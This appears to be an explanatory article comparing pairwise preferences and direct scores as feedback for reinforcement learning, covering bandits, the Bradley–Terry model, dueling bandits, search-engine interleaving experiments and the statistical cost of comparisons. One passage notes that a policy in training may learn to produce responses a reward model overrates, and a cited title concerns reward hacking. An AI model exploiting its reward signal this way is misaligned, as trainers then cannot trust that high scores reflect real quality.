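# Pairwise preferences or direct rewards in reinforcement learning: when each is the better feedback

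## Absolute and relative feedback, and what access to a reward means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to feedback on the results. Engineers use it to train programs that play games and control robots, and AI companies use it to turn language models, which at first only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions and write code. Feedback is absolute when a person or a program judges one output on its own, for example by giving it a mark out of ten or checking whether it passes a test. It is relative when the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one. Researchers disagree about which kind serves learning better. The choice affects what companies pay annotators to do and what the training algorithm maximises.

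### From slot machines to prompts

The simplest setting for the question is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown average payout, and must repeatedly choose which one to play. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) defines the problem as a repeated choice among a set of actions, usually called arms, where each choice brings a payoff that the player observes. The player never sees the payoffs the other arms would have given, and so must balance exploitation, staying with the arm that has done best so far, against exploration, trying others that might do better. Thompson, who first studied the problem in 1933, had in mind clinical trials, where the choice is which treatment to give the next patient.

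The usual measure of failure is regret, the total loss from choosing arms worse than the best one. Suppose three arms pay 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 coins per pull on average, and a player pulls them 70, 20 and 10 times. The expected regret is 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3, or 5 coins. This calculation requires payoffs to be numbers on a common scale.

In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information, called the context, before each choice, and the best arm depends on it. Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further after it has learned from a large body of text, fits this description closely. The prompt is the context, a whole response is the arm, and the response's score is the payoff. The language model itself is the policy, the rule for choosing, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues,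 2026) applies this correspondence to mathematics problems. A batch of 32 questions is 32 contexts arriving together, one answer to each question is one pull of an arm, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Unlike a full reinforcement-learning problem, this setting has no changing states or delayed consequences, because an answer does not alter the next question.

Fine-tuning on such problems differs from playing slot machines in two ways. It is easier in that a reward of 1 shows at once that the learner has found a best arm, which no single slot machine payout can show. It is harder in that the trainer wants good answers to questions that never came up in training.

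Language generation can also be described more finely. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each token can be treated as an action and the text so far as the state. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents both descriptions. Even in the token-by-token description, the whole response gets one score at the end, and the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) then has to spread that score back over the tokens. The bandit description is usually enough for questions about feedback, since people and programs mostly judge whole responses. It is less suited to an agent that takes many steps, where an early action changes what comes later.

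One thing is missing from the casino picture. Trainers seldom let a model chase reward freely; they charge it for moving away from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective, which the policy π should maximise, as

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response written by the policy π, r(x, y) is the reward, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses from π. If π is ten times as likely as π₀ to write a response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the trainer in effect deducts 0.23 from that response's reward.

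Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model based on human judgments is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Second, without the penalty, the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Accuracy is less of a concern when a program computes the reward, and Xie and colleagues, who train on checked answers, use a penalty coefficient of only 0.001.

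The objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the starting model toward high-reward responses. If the starting model writes response A a tenth as often as response B, and A earns one more unit of reward, then a β of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of A to B by e², about 7.4, which leaves B slightly more likely. A β of 0.1 multiplies it by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which makes A about 2,200 times as likely as B. A response that the starting model would never write stays at zero probability whatever its reward. In practice, algorithms such as PPO only approach this solution, because a prompt has too many possible responses to list. The rewards affect the ratio of A to B only through their difference.

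### Two distinctions that are often merged

Arguments about feedback tend to run together how many outputs the judge looks at and how much information the verdict carries.

Absolute feedback judges a single output, while relative feedback compares two or more. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts feedback as relative only if the judge sees the outputs explicitly contrasted in an immediate shared context. Without this condition, marking fifty essays in a row would count as relative feedback, because the marker to some extent compares each essay with the ones before.

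Ordinal feedback gives only an order, while cardinal feedback also gives the distances between the items. For feedback to be cardinal, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) require in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that an improvement of 5 be worth exactly five improvements of 1. Both absolute and relative feedback can be either ordinal or cardinal.

| | Ordinal (order only) | Cardinal (order and distance) |
|---|---|---|
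| Absolute (one output) | "Acceptable" | "7 out of 10" |
| Relative (two outputs) | "A beats B" | "A is worth 5 dollars more than B" |

A rating of "acceptable" places an output above a threshold, and so above every output that fell below it, but doesn't show by how much. A rating of "7 out of 10" looks cardinal, but it is only cardinal if the step from 6 to 7 means as much as the step from 2 to 3, and raters rarely commit to using the scale that way. Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary rating scales are not cardinal, since one point out of five is not meaningfully a fifth as good as five. They instead ask annotators how much they would pay to have one response replaced by another, reasoning that five dollars is five times one dollar. This assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator, and the annotators only stated the sums and did not pay them.

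Graded comparisons are an intermediate case. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training, shows five-step comparison forms that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-step form that doesn't allow ties. These judgments are relative, and they rank the margins between A and B without measuring them.

Much of the literature uses only two of the four cells. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) contrasts "direct-scoring (cardinal)" with "comparative (ordinal)" measurements, as though the words in each pair were synonyms. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) likewise calls five-point ratings cardinal and pairwise choices ordinal. Even the formal definition in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement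 Learning* allows relative feedback only the values "greater", "less" and "equal", so it cannot express the five dollars.

The shorthand mainly causes problems when someone has to explain a result. Suppose annotators agree with one another more when they compare outputs than when they score them. The reason could be that they saw both outputs side by side, or that making a single choice is easier than giving a number. An experiment that changes both at once cannot separate these explanations. The complaint that comparisons discard information is ambiguous in the same way. It applies to "A beats B" but hardly at all to a comparison that states in dollars how much better A is.

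### How comparisons become numbers

People have been estimating quantities from pairwise preferences for a century, although each preference records only which of two items was judged better. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an item, such as a handwriting specimen, varies from one look to the next. When two specimens are close in quality, the impressions overlap, and the person sometimes picks the one that is usually less impressive. The distance between specimens A and B can therefore be estimated from the share of judgments that favor A. A share of 55% means they are close, and 99% means they are far apart. Thurstone spaced the scale so that the impressions follow a normal curve, and noted that its zero is arbitrary, so any specimen can serve as the origin.

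Work on language models mostly uses a near relative, the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who had worked it out for chess in 1928. With r for reward, it reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(A) − r(B) ) ) )

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two options have rewards of 2 and 1, the first is preferred with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability because only the difference matters. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 88% when they differ by 2, and more than 99% when they differ by 5.

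The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of Thurstone's normal one, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted results are usually very similar. Both models make a stronger assumption, that a single number for each item accounts for all its contests. In the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that odds multiply, which can be checked against data. If A beats B 73% of the time, at odds of 2.7 to 1, and B beats C equally often, then A must beat C at odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time.

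Comparisons, then, settle rewards only up to a constant. Add 100 to every reward and every predicted verdict stays as it was. In fine-tuning the freedom is larger, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has an undetermined constant of its own. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The exact solution above shows why. A constant added to all rewards for one prompt multiplies the weight of every response to it by the same factor, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. (Actual algorithms can be less forgiving: Wu and colleagues point out that PPO may give different results for equivalent rewards.)

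The constant therefore doesn't matter when choosing among answers to one prompt. But comparisons alone cannot show whether the model did better on a tax question than on a poem, or whether the preferred answer in a pair was any good, since both answers could be wrong.

Doubling the rewards to 4 and 2 raises the predicted preference to 88%, so the data do determine the unit of the scale, but that unit measures how consistently people choose. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two corrections, one to an obvious spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. Each would win nearly every comparison with the uncorrected text, so the model would assign equally large improvements to both. They add that preference datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to show how often people prefer one option to the other. The Bradley–Terry model therefore relies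 on an assumption to turn ordinal feedback into cardinal rewards.

### Four degrees of access to a reward

A gambler at a casino slot machine sees a numerical reward after every pull. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a learner that has no reward signal and can only put queries to an "oracle", in practice a human labeller, whose replies give hints about the reward. There are several kinds of access between these two cases, and all of them may provide a signal that differs from the true reward, the quantity the trainer wants to maximise.

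In the best case, a program computes the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives as examples checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one and whether code passes its tests. The program returns the same score every time and needs very little computation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward with one part that checks the final answer and another that checks that the answer is in the required format, so that the program can find it. The same paper notes that checking becomes difficult because one answer can have many equivalent notations and a correct proof can take many forms. Even with a good check, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes, a trainer may also care about style, consistency or length, and has to decide how much each should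 count.

A trainer may instead sample the reward as noisy ratings, each an imperfect observation of an underlying average. Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 university students rate 800 machine translations from German on a five-point scale. They trained a translation system directly on the logged ratings, and also on the predictions of an estimator fitted to them. They used the estimator because training requires far more judgments than 16 students can supply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that a learner waiting for each human score can learn only as fast as the person scores, and that people find it hard to give consistent numbers.

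That estimator is an example of a reward model, a network that predicts the score a person would give or imply. Trainers can fit one to ratings or, through the Bradley–Terry formula, to comparisons, and it can then score any single response, including those no person has read. Its scores are estimates, and a policy in training may learn to produce responses that the model overrates. A judge model, a language model that scores responses in place of a person, also gives estimates. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* discusses a version in which the judge assesses a response against each item of a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and the trainer combines the results into one number. That number is only as good as the judge's assessments, though it is easy to mistake for a computed reward because a machine produces it.

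A learner has the weakest access to a reward when it receives only comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues assume that human choices come from a latent reward "which we do not have access to", and the learner sees only which response won. Dueling-bandit research starts from the same position. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) formalizes fine-tuning this way, as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty in which the learner receives preferences between responses instead of rewards. Its most general version directly assigns each pair of responses a probability that one beats the other, without assuming that a reward exists.

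Anyone who has scores can turn them into preferences by keeping the order and discarding the numbers, and trainers do this. Lambert describes preference pairs that set a correct solution to a mathematics problem against an incorrect one, and others that set a highly rated response against a poorly rated one. Recovering scores from preferences requires an assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry model.

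A trainer therefore has to decide both which signal to collect and which signal the training algorithm should use, and the two can differ. A team may ask annotators for comparisons, fit a reward model to them and train on its scores for single responses, so that relative feedback from people reaches the algorithm as absolute scores. Wu and colleagues score two responses with such a reward model, then update the policy only on the difference between the scores. Rafailov and colleagues skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

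## The case for comparisons where no reward can be measured

A learner gets less information from seeing which of two options won than from seeing their scores, so the case for comparisons starts with settings where nobody can supply good scores. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) makes this case, using as its main example a search system that a company installs for a new customer's internal documents. The system comes with several ranking functions, which are programs that order the results, and the company does not know which one will work best on these documents. An ordinary bandit algorithm would try each function and record its payoff, but the payoff here is how good the results seem to the people searching, which the company has no way to measure.

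The argument has three premises: some rewards have no natural scale or are hard to measure, comparing two options by such a reward is easy, and the comparisons are reliable even where ratings would not be. Yue and colleagues give the taste of food and the attractiveness of products as further examples of such rewards. The argument allows that a reward exists even when it can't be measured. Yue and colleagues suppose that people often behave as if they were maximising a payoff, so an observer can infer from their behaviour which of two options they prefer. They also accept that some settings have a usable reward, such as web advertising, where a learner can observe revenue and earlier researchers had built ordinary bandit algorithms on it.

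Gajane and Urvoy (2015) argue in *Utlity-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* that people will more readily say they prefer football to tennis than rate football at 48 out of 50 and tennis at 32. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its premises on people. Yue and colleagues rely instead on an experiment that one of them, Thorsten Joachims, had published with Filip Radlinski and Madhu Kurup the year before. It used a method that gets search users to compare two rankings without knowing it.

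### Turning clicks into comparisons

A search engine can easily record clicks, but the number of clicks is hard to interpret as a score. Someone who opens four results may have found four useful papers, or three useless ones before a good one. Someone who opens none may have given up, or may have read the answer on the results page.

The standard way to compare two ranking functions is an A/B test. A company shows ranking A to one random group of users and ranking B to another, then compares the groups on some measure, such as the share of queries that lead to a click. This is absolute feedback, since each user responds to only one ranking. Interleaving, which Joachims first proposed, merges the two rankings into a single list that every user sees.

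Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski (2015), in *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*, describe the most common version, team draft interleaving. It resembles the way two captains pick teams for a friendly match:

1. If both rankings begin with the same results, the program copies these to the top of the merged list. Clicks on them count for neither side.
2. The program tosses a coin to decide which ranking picks first. That ranking adds its highest result that is not yet on the list, and then the other ranking does the same.
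3. The program repeats the toss and the two picks until the list is long enough.
4. Each click counts for the ranking that contributed the clicked result. The ranking with more clicks over all queries wins.

Suppose ranking A has the documents P, Q, R, S in that order and ranking B has P, S, T, Q. Both start with P, so P goes on top and clicks on it count for neither ranking. A wins the first coin toss and adds Q, then B adds S. B wins the second toss and adds T, then A adds R. The user sees P, Q, S, T, R. A click on Q or R counts as a vote for A, and a click on S or T counts as a vote for B. Someone who clicked at random would favour neither ranking in the long run, because the coin gives both the same chance of the higher places.

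### The arXiv.org experiment

In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested whether measures of user behaviour tracked the quality of search rankings on arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers. They needed rankings whose order of quality they already knew, so they made the site's own ranking function worse by different amounts and checked which measures put the versions in the right order.

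With the amount of data collected, none of the eight absolute measures tested reliably reflected the quality of the rankings. These measures included the number of clicks, how often users reworded their queries and how often users left without clicking on anything. Two tests based on interleaved lists gave consistent results that matched the known order, and most of these results were statistically significant.

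Their explanation, which the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) quotes at length, is that the two kinds of test rest on different assumptions. An absolute measure is useful only if behaviour changes with quality along some fixed scale, so that better results always bring, say, more clicks. A paired test assumes only that users can recognise the better alternative when given both. The researchers took the design from sensory analysis, the study of qualities such as taste and sound, in which experimenters have long given people two samples and asked which they prefer.

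### Larger tests at commercial search engines

The qualification about the amount of data matters because a commercial search engine has far more traffic than an archive of scientific papers. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) used data from two major commercial search engines and a scientific one. It compared five A/B tests with interleaving experiments on the same rankings, and the A/B tests needed 145 times as much data to reach statistical significance.

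Schuth and colleagues studied 38 pairs of ranking functions from the normal development of a commercial web search engine in 2014, with more than 3 billion clicks in all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference, an A/B test needed between 10 million and 100 million queries, while interleaving needed between 100,000 and 1 million.

Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022) ran ten product search experiments at Amazon, each with between 2.6 million and 54 million shopping sessions, and reported them in *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*. They credited the rankings with revenue instead of clicks. Interleaving still reached significance with, on average, about one sixtieth of the data that the A/B tests needed.

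Part of this gain may have little to do with comparing. Bi and colleagues attribute it both to the dueling-bandit premise that people's choices between alternatives are more informative than separate observations of each, and to interleaving, which shows both rankings to the same users making the same searches. In an A/B test, a ranking can look better because its group happens to contain more habitual clickers, and averaging out such differences takes a lot of data. These experiments do not show how much each reason contributes. If a company could get every user to score both rankings separately, it would also remove the differences between users while using absolute feedback.

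Detecting small differences is also of little use if the method measures the wrong thing. Schuth and colleagues checked how often interleaving picked the same winner as a full-size A/B test, using eight measures of user satisfaction. Several of these depend on "satisfied" clicks, which a classifier identifies mainly from how long the user stays on the page. Agreement was highest, at 76%, for the share of queries with a satisfied click on the top result. It was 63% for the share of queries with any click, and 42% to 53%, about the level of chance, for the four measures based on how long a user takes to click.

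Raw clicks are an unreliable measure of preference because people also click on results with attractive titles or highlighted words, whether or not the page is useful. When Schuth and colleagues counted only satisfied clicks in the interleaved lists, agreement with the full-size A/B tests on the share of queries with a satisfied click rose from 71% to 87%. With 38 pairs, these percentages are rough, and only those above 68% differ significantly from chance. An A/B test with no more queries than interleaving used would have agreed with its own full-size result only about 60% of the time.

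Bi and colleagues found a fault in the merging procedure. Amazon stores results for frequent queries in advance, so the researchers wanted a method that produces few different lists. They chose balanced interleaving, in which a single coin toss decides which ranking goes first and the merged list then draws from the two rankings alternately. When a product appears in both rankings, their version credits the ranking that placed it higher.

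Suppose a new ranking copies the old one but inserts one extra product near the top. Every product below it moves down a place, so the old ranking gets the credit for those products because it placed them higher. The new ranking gets credit only for the inserted product. In a four-product example from Bi and colleagues, a user who clicks at random gives the old ranking three times as much credit as the new one. In three of the ten experiments, balanced interleaving picked the ranking that had lost the A/B test. Bi and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each ranking's credit by its share of the positions where it could have earned any, and the corrected method agreed with the A/B test in all ten.

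Both papers judge interleaving by whether it reproduces the results of A/B tests. Radlinski and his co-authors had found absolute measures unreliable on a small site, whereas these companies could measure satisfied clicks or revenue well enough if they waited for the data. The commercial evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the first premise, namely that a reward of sorts can often be measured in web search, but comparisons need one or two orders of magnitude less data. For a small site, or for an improvement too slight to detect in any feasible A/B test, needing that much more data is in practice much the same as having no reward.

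### A bandit problem without payoffs

Yue and colleagues turned the search engineer's problem into mathematics. In a dueling bandit, a learner has K options and T rounds. In each round it picks two options and observes only which one wins. They write the probability that option b beats option b′ as

P(b beats b′) = 1/2 + ε(b, b′)

so ε is the margin over an even chance. If b wins 60% of the time, ε is 0.1. They assume that the outcomes of the duels are independent, that win rates stay constant, and that the options have a single order in which the better of any two wins more than half the time. (This excludes cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

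Regret needs a new definition, because the learner observes no payoff. Yue and colleagues use the best option's margin over the options that the learner chose. They define two versions. For a round in which the learner picks b₁ and b₂, with b\* as the best option,

strong regret = ε(b\*, b₁) + ε(b\*, b₂)

weak regret = the smaller of ε(b\*, b₁) and ε(b\*, b₂)

Suppose the best option beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time. A duel between A and B adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to strong regret and 0.1 to weak regret. A duel between the best option and B adds 0.2 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. Strong regret suits interleaved search, where the user gets a mixture of both rankings. Weak regret would suit a diner who tastes two dishes and finishes the better one. Under either definition, a learner that has found the best option can pair it with itself in every remaining round without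 adding regret.

Comparisons leave the overall level of the rewards unknown here, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, but a learner can keep regret low without knowing that level. Gajane and Urvoy show this in a version of the problem where each option has a hidden value in every round. The learner sees only which of its two options has the higher value, or that they tie. It receives the average of the two values but never sees it. Every duel is a tie whether all the options are worth 0 or all are worth 1.

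The learner does not need to tell these two cases apart, because regret depends only on differences. Playing the pair (A, C) instead of (B, C) changes the gain by half the difference between A's value and B's, and when values are either 0 or 1, a duel between A and B reveals that difference exactly. Gajane and Urvoy use this to prove that regret need only grow with the square root of the number of rounds, T, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the values change unfavourably from round to round. In their classification of problems where learners do not see their own losses, regret grows as T to the power 2/3 for harder problems and as T for hopeless ones. For 10,000 rounds, the square root of T is 100, T to the power 2/3 is about 460, and T is 10,000. Ordinary bandits whose values change in this way also have square-root regret, so hiding the rewards does not move the problem into a harder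 class.

### How Interleaved Filter finds the best option

When win rates stay constant, Yue and colleagues can achieve regret that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of comparisons. This requires two more assumptions about any three options i, j and k where i is better than j and j is better than k.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires ε(i, k) to be at least as large as both ε(i, j) and ε(j, k). If i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 70% of the time, then i must beat k at least 70% of the time.

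Under the stochastic triangle inequality, ε(i, k) is no larger than ε(i, j) + ε(j, k), so in the same example i can beat k at most 80% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, as does the version of Thurstone's model in which all options vary equally. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, to get 3.5 to 1, or about 78%. The conditions are looser than either model, since they allow any figure between 70% and 80%.

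The algorithm is called Interleaved Filter, here because it interleaves several contests in time. The better of its two versions works like this:

1. Pick one option at random as the candidate.
2. Let the candidate duel each remaining rival once, and keep repeating this. For each rival, record the candidate's share of wins and a confidence interval around it.
3. Whenever an interval lies entirely above one half, eliminate that rival.
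4. Whenever an interval lies entirely below one half, eliminate the candidate and make the rival that beat it the new candidate. At the same moment, eliminate every other rival that has lost more than half its duels with the old candidate, even if the evidence is not yet conclusive. Erase the records and return to step 2.
5. When one option remains, use it for all the remaining rounds.

Strong stochastic transitivity justifies eliminating rivals on inconclusive evidence in step 4, which Yue and colleagues call pruning. If a pruned rival were actually better than the new candidate, it would have beaten the old candidate at least as often as the new candidate did, so it would be very unlikely to have lost most of its duels. Yue and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong pruning is as small as the chance of a wrong result in a finished match.

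The interval after t duels is the observed share of wins plus or minus √(ln(1/δ)/t), where δ, the permitted chance of error, is 1/(TK²). With 5 options and 10,000 rounds, δ is 1 in 250,000 and ln(1/δ) is 12.43. If one option wins 60% of the duels, the match ends when the interval is narrower than 0.1 on each side, which takes 12.43/0.01, or roughly 1,240 duels. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would exclude an even split after about 100 duels. The algorithm uses a stricter test because a mistake could leave it using an inferior option in every remaining round. The number of duels needed rises slowly with the length of the task, so with a million rounds the match would take about 1,700 duels.

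The number of duels depends far more on how close the two options are. The table gives the approximate length of a match between the best option and a rival, and the strong regret that match adds, again with 5 options and 10,000 rounds.

| Best option's win rate | Duels needed | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4,970 | 249 |
| 60% | 1,240 | 124 |
| 70% | 310 | 62 |
| 90% | 80 | 31 |

Suppose the best option beats each of the other four 60% of the time. If the algorithm happens to start with that option as its candidate, the four matches take about 4,970 duels in total, or about half the available rounds, and the strong regret is just under 500. Choosing both options at random in all 10,000 rounds would produce a regret of 1,600. If the first candidate is instead one of the other four, and they are about equally weak, most of the early duels involve two weak options and the total regret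 rises to roughly 1,050.

In general, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(K/ε) · log T

where ε is now the margin by which the best option beats the second best. A match takes on the order of log T / ε² duels and each costs about ε, so a match costs about log T / ε. Pruning keeps the expected number of matches proportional to K. (Without it, the bound has an extra factor of log K.) Halving the margin therefore doubles the regret, because each match takes four times as many duels at half the price.

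No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Yue and colleagues prove it by imagining several possible worlds, each with a different best option that leads by the same margin ε. A learner that performs well in all these worlds has to use each inferior option about log T / ε² times to rule out the world where that option is the best, and each use adds ε to its regret. Regret grows in the same way with the number of options, the gap and the number of rounds in ordinary bandits with fixed average payoffs, so a learner that receives only comparisons may have regret that is larger by a constant factor, but it does not grow faster.

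### From search users to hired annotators

Annotators hired to compare a language model's answers state an opinion, whereas a search user who wants a particular paper just clicks on what looks useful. *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* quotes the arXiv.org study's reasons for using clicks, which are that they cost essentially nothing, arrive in real time and reflect what users value instead of what distant judges do. Annotators' comparisons have none of these advantages, since a company has to pay and wait for them, and the annotator usually did not ask the question. Schuth and colleagues have the same worry about the trained judges who rate search results, because these judges have to guess what the searcher wanted. Much of the case for interleaving is therefore a case against hired judges, whether they score or compare.

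The premise that some rewards have no natural scale carries over best. The helpfulness of advice and the quality of a poem, like taste, have no unit of measurement. The premise does not apply where a program can compute the reward.

Whether the reward is hard to measure is a different question in annotation than in search. In search, the alternative to a comparison was a click statistic that reflected both the quality of the results and users' habits. In annotation, the alternative is to ask the same person for a rating. Ratings may well be less consistent than comparisons, but that depends on how people rate, and experiments with clicks cannot settle it. The taste test is a closer precedent for annotation than interleaving is, because tasters state an opinion.

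The assumption that comparisons are easy holds less well for annotation. Interleaving requires no extra effort from the user, who reads one list of results as usual. An annotator has to read both answers, and if they are long reports or programs, understanding them well enough to choose can take far more work than choosing.

The search experiments showed only that comparisons are reliable when totaled over hundreds of thousands of queries. A single click is weak evidence. The same blog post mentions later work by Radlinski in which detecting a small change in relevance took about ten times as many clicks as expert judgments. A careful annotator's judgment may therefore be as informative as several clicks. But preference datasets typically contain only one judgment for each pair of answers, as Whitfill and Slocum observed, so an error on a particular pair can't be averaged out.

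The options being compared also differ. Yue and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning from pairs compared individual items, such as two documents, while their duels compare whole ranking functions. For language models, the corresponding duel is between two models over many prompts. A company with five candidate versions of an assistant could run Interleaved Filter almost unchanged by showing users answers from two versions at a time. But in training on answers to a single prompt, every possible answer is a separate option, and there are so many that a regret proportional to their number is useless. At about the same time, Yue and Joachims studied a version for such large spaces, in which the learner gradually adjusts a ranking function's parameters in the direction that wins duels.

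Regret may be the wrong thing to minimise when annotators make the comparisons. It measures the harm to users who get inferior results while the system is still learning, and an annotator who reads a bad answer suffers no such harm. The company mostly cares how many comparisons it has to buy. Yue and colleagues discuss older tournament algorithms that suit this case because they find the best option with few comparisons and count every comparison equally. Such a tournament could be disastrous on a live search engine. If one poor ranking beat another 51% of the time, Interleaved Filter's standard of confidence would require about 124,000 comparisons to separate them, and users would get poor results in every one. With annotators, those comparisons would waste money, but each would cost no more than any other.

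A product can sometimes collect comparisons from behaviour. A code editor could offer two completions and record which one the programmer keeps. Like the search experiments, this would gather preferences from real users at low cost. It would also have the problem that Schuth and colleagues encountered, because the completion a programmer accepts at a glance may not be the one that works.

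## The case for scores, which carry information that comparisons lose

Many people can give a usable score, if only a rough one, and asking them for a comparison instead loses information. If a reader scores two answers 8 and 3, we learn that the first is better by a wide margin, but if the reader only picks the first, we can't tell whether it won by five points or half a point. This loss is modest when the goal is to find the better answer, and more data can make up for it. The loss is larger when the goal is to measure how much better that answer is, and in some cases more data does not help.

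### The cost of recording only the winner

Suppose a rater's impression of a response equals its true quality plus a random error, and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s. A trainer wants to estimate d, the difference in quality between responses A and B, and can pay raters to read 2n responses.

With ratings, n raters mark A and n raters mark B, and the trainer subtracts one average from the other. Each average has variance s²/n. The variances of independent errors add, so the estimated gap has variance

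2s²/n

With comparisons, n raters each read both responses and report only which impression was higher. The difference between the two impressions is d plus an error with variance 2s², so A wins with probability Φ(d/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The trainer observes A's share of the wins and works backward to d. When the responses are nearly equal, two quantities determine the precision:

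1. A's share of the wins has variance 1/(4n), the same as the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin.
2. A small change in d changes A's expected share by 1/(2s√π) times as much, which is the slope of the curve at its midpoint.

Dividing the variance by the square of the slope gives

(1/(4n)) × 4πs² = πs²/n

This variance is π/2 (about 1.57) times the variance for ratings, so comparisons need about 57% more reading for the same precision. If s is one point on a ten-point scale, 100 ratings of each response estimate the gap with a typical error of 0.14 points. With 100 comparisons, the typical error is 0.18 points, and matching the precision of the ratings takes about 157 comparisons.

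The 57% figure depends on how the errors are distributed. A comparison records only the sign of a difference, and *Asymptotic Comparisons of Tests*, a set of lecture notes, works out how much efficiency a statistical test loses by using signs instead of averages. The relative efficiency of signs is (2f(0)σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and f(0) is the height of their distribution at zero. For normal errors this is 2/π, or 64%, so comparisons need 57% more data. For logistic errors, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes, it is 82%, and comparisons need only 22% more data. Signs do better than averages when errors are mostly small but sometimes very large. With the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and thick tails, they are twice as efficient. A rater who types 1 instead of 10 can distort an average, but the same slip in a comparison changes only one vote.

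The result also depends on whether annotators spend more time reading or judging. If the responses are short and judging takes most of the time, a fair test sets n comparisons against n ratings, with half the ratings for each response. The variance for ratings is then 4s²/n, and comparisons need about a fifth fewer judgments than ratings for the same precision.

The calculation assumes that people make errors of the same size in both tasks. If people compared two things by scoring each and reporting the higher score, a list of scores would contain every comparison, and comparisons could never do better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) rejects this account because in most of its experiments, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores. It also proves that, given enough judgments, the better method depends only on the size of the two errors and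 the range of qualities, not on the number of items. A single score for A helps to compare it with every other item, but comparing A with B and B with C also gives information about how A compares with C.

All of this concerns near ties. When one response is much better, comparisons quickly show which one it is but measure the distance poorly.

| True gap | Better response's share of wins | Variance of comparisons, relative to ratings |
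|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 × s | 76% | 1.9 |
| 2 × s | 92% | 3.4 |
| 3 × s | 98% | 9.4 |

When the gap is three times s, the better option wins about 98 of 100 comparisons. If it won 96 or 99 by chance, the trainer would estimate the gap at 2.5 or 3.3 times s, respectively. Ratings measure a wide gap as precisely as a narrow one, at least until they reach the end of the scale.

### Strict and lenient raters

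Raters also differ in strictness. If this difference has variance t² and each rater marks only one of the two responses, strictness adds to the error of every mark, and the variance of the estimated gap becomes 2(s² + t²)/n. Strictness does not affect comparisons, because a strict rater thinks less of both responses and still picks the same winner. Comparisons are therefore more precise when πs² is less than 2(s² + t²), which happens when t exceeds about three quarters of s.

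If s and t are both one point, separate ratings have a variance of 4/n and comparisons have a variance of 3.14/n. But if the same rater scores both responses and the trainer subtracts one score from the other, the rater's strictness cancels out and the variance falls to 2/n. Comparisons had the advantage over separate ratings because one person read both responses, and the trainer can arrange that with scores too.

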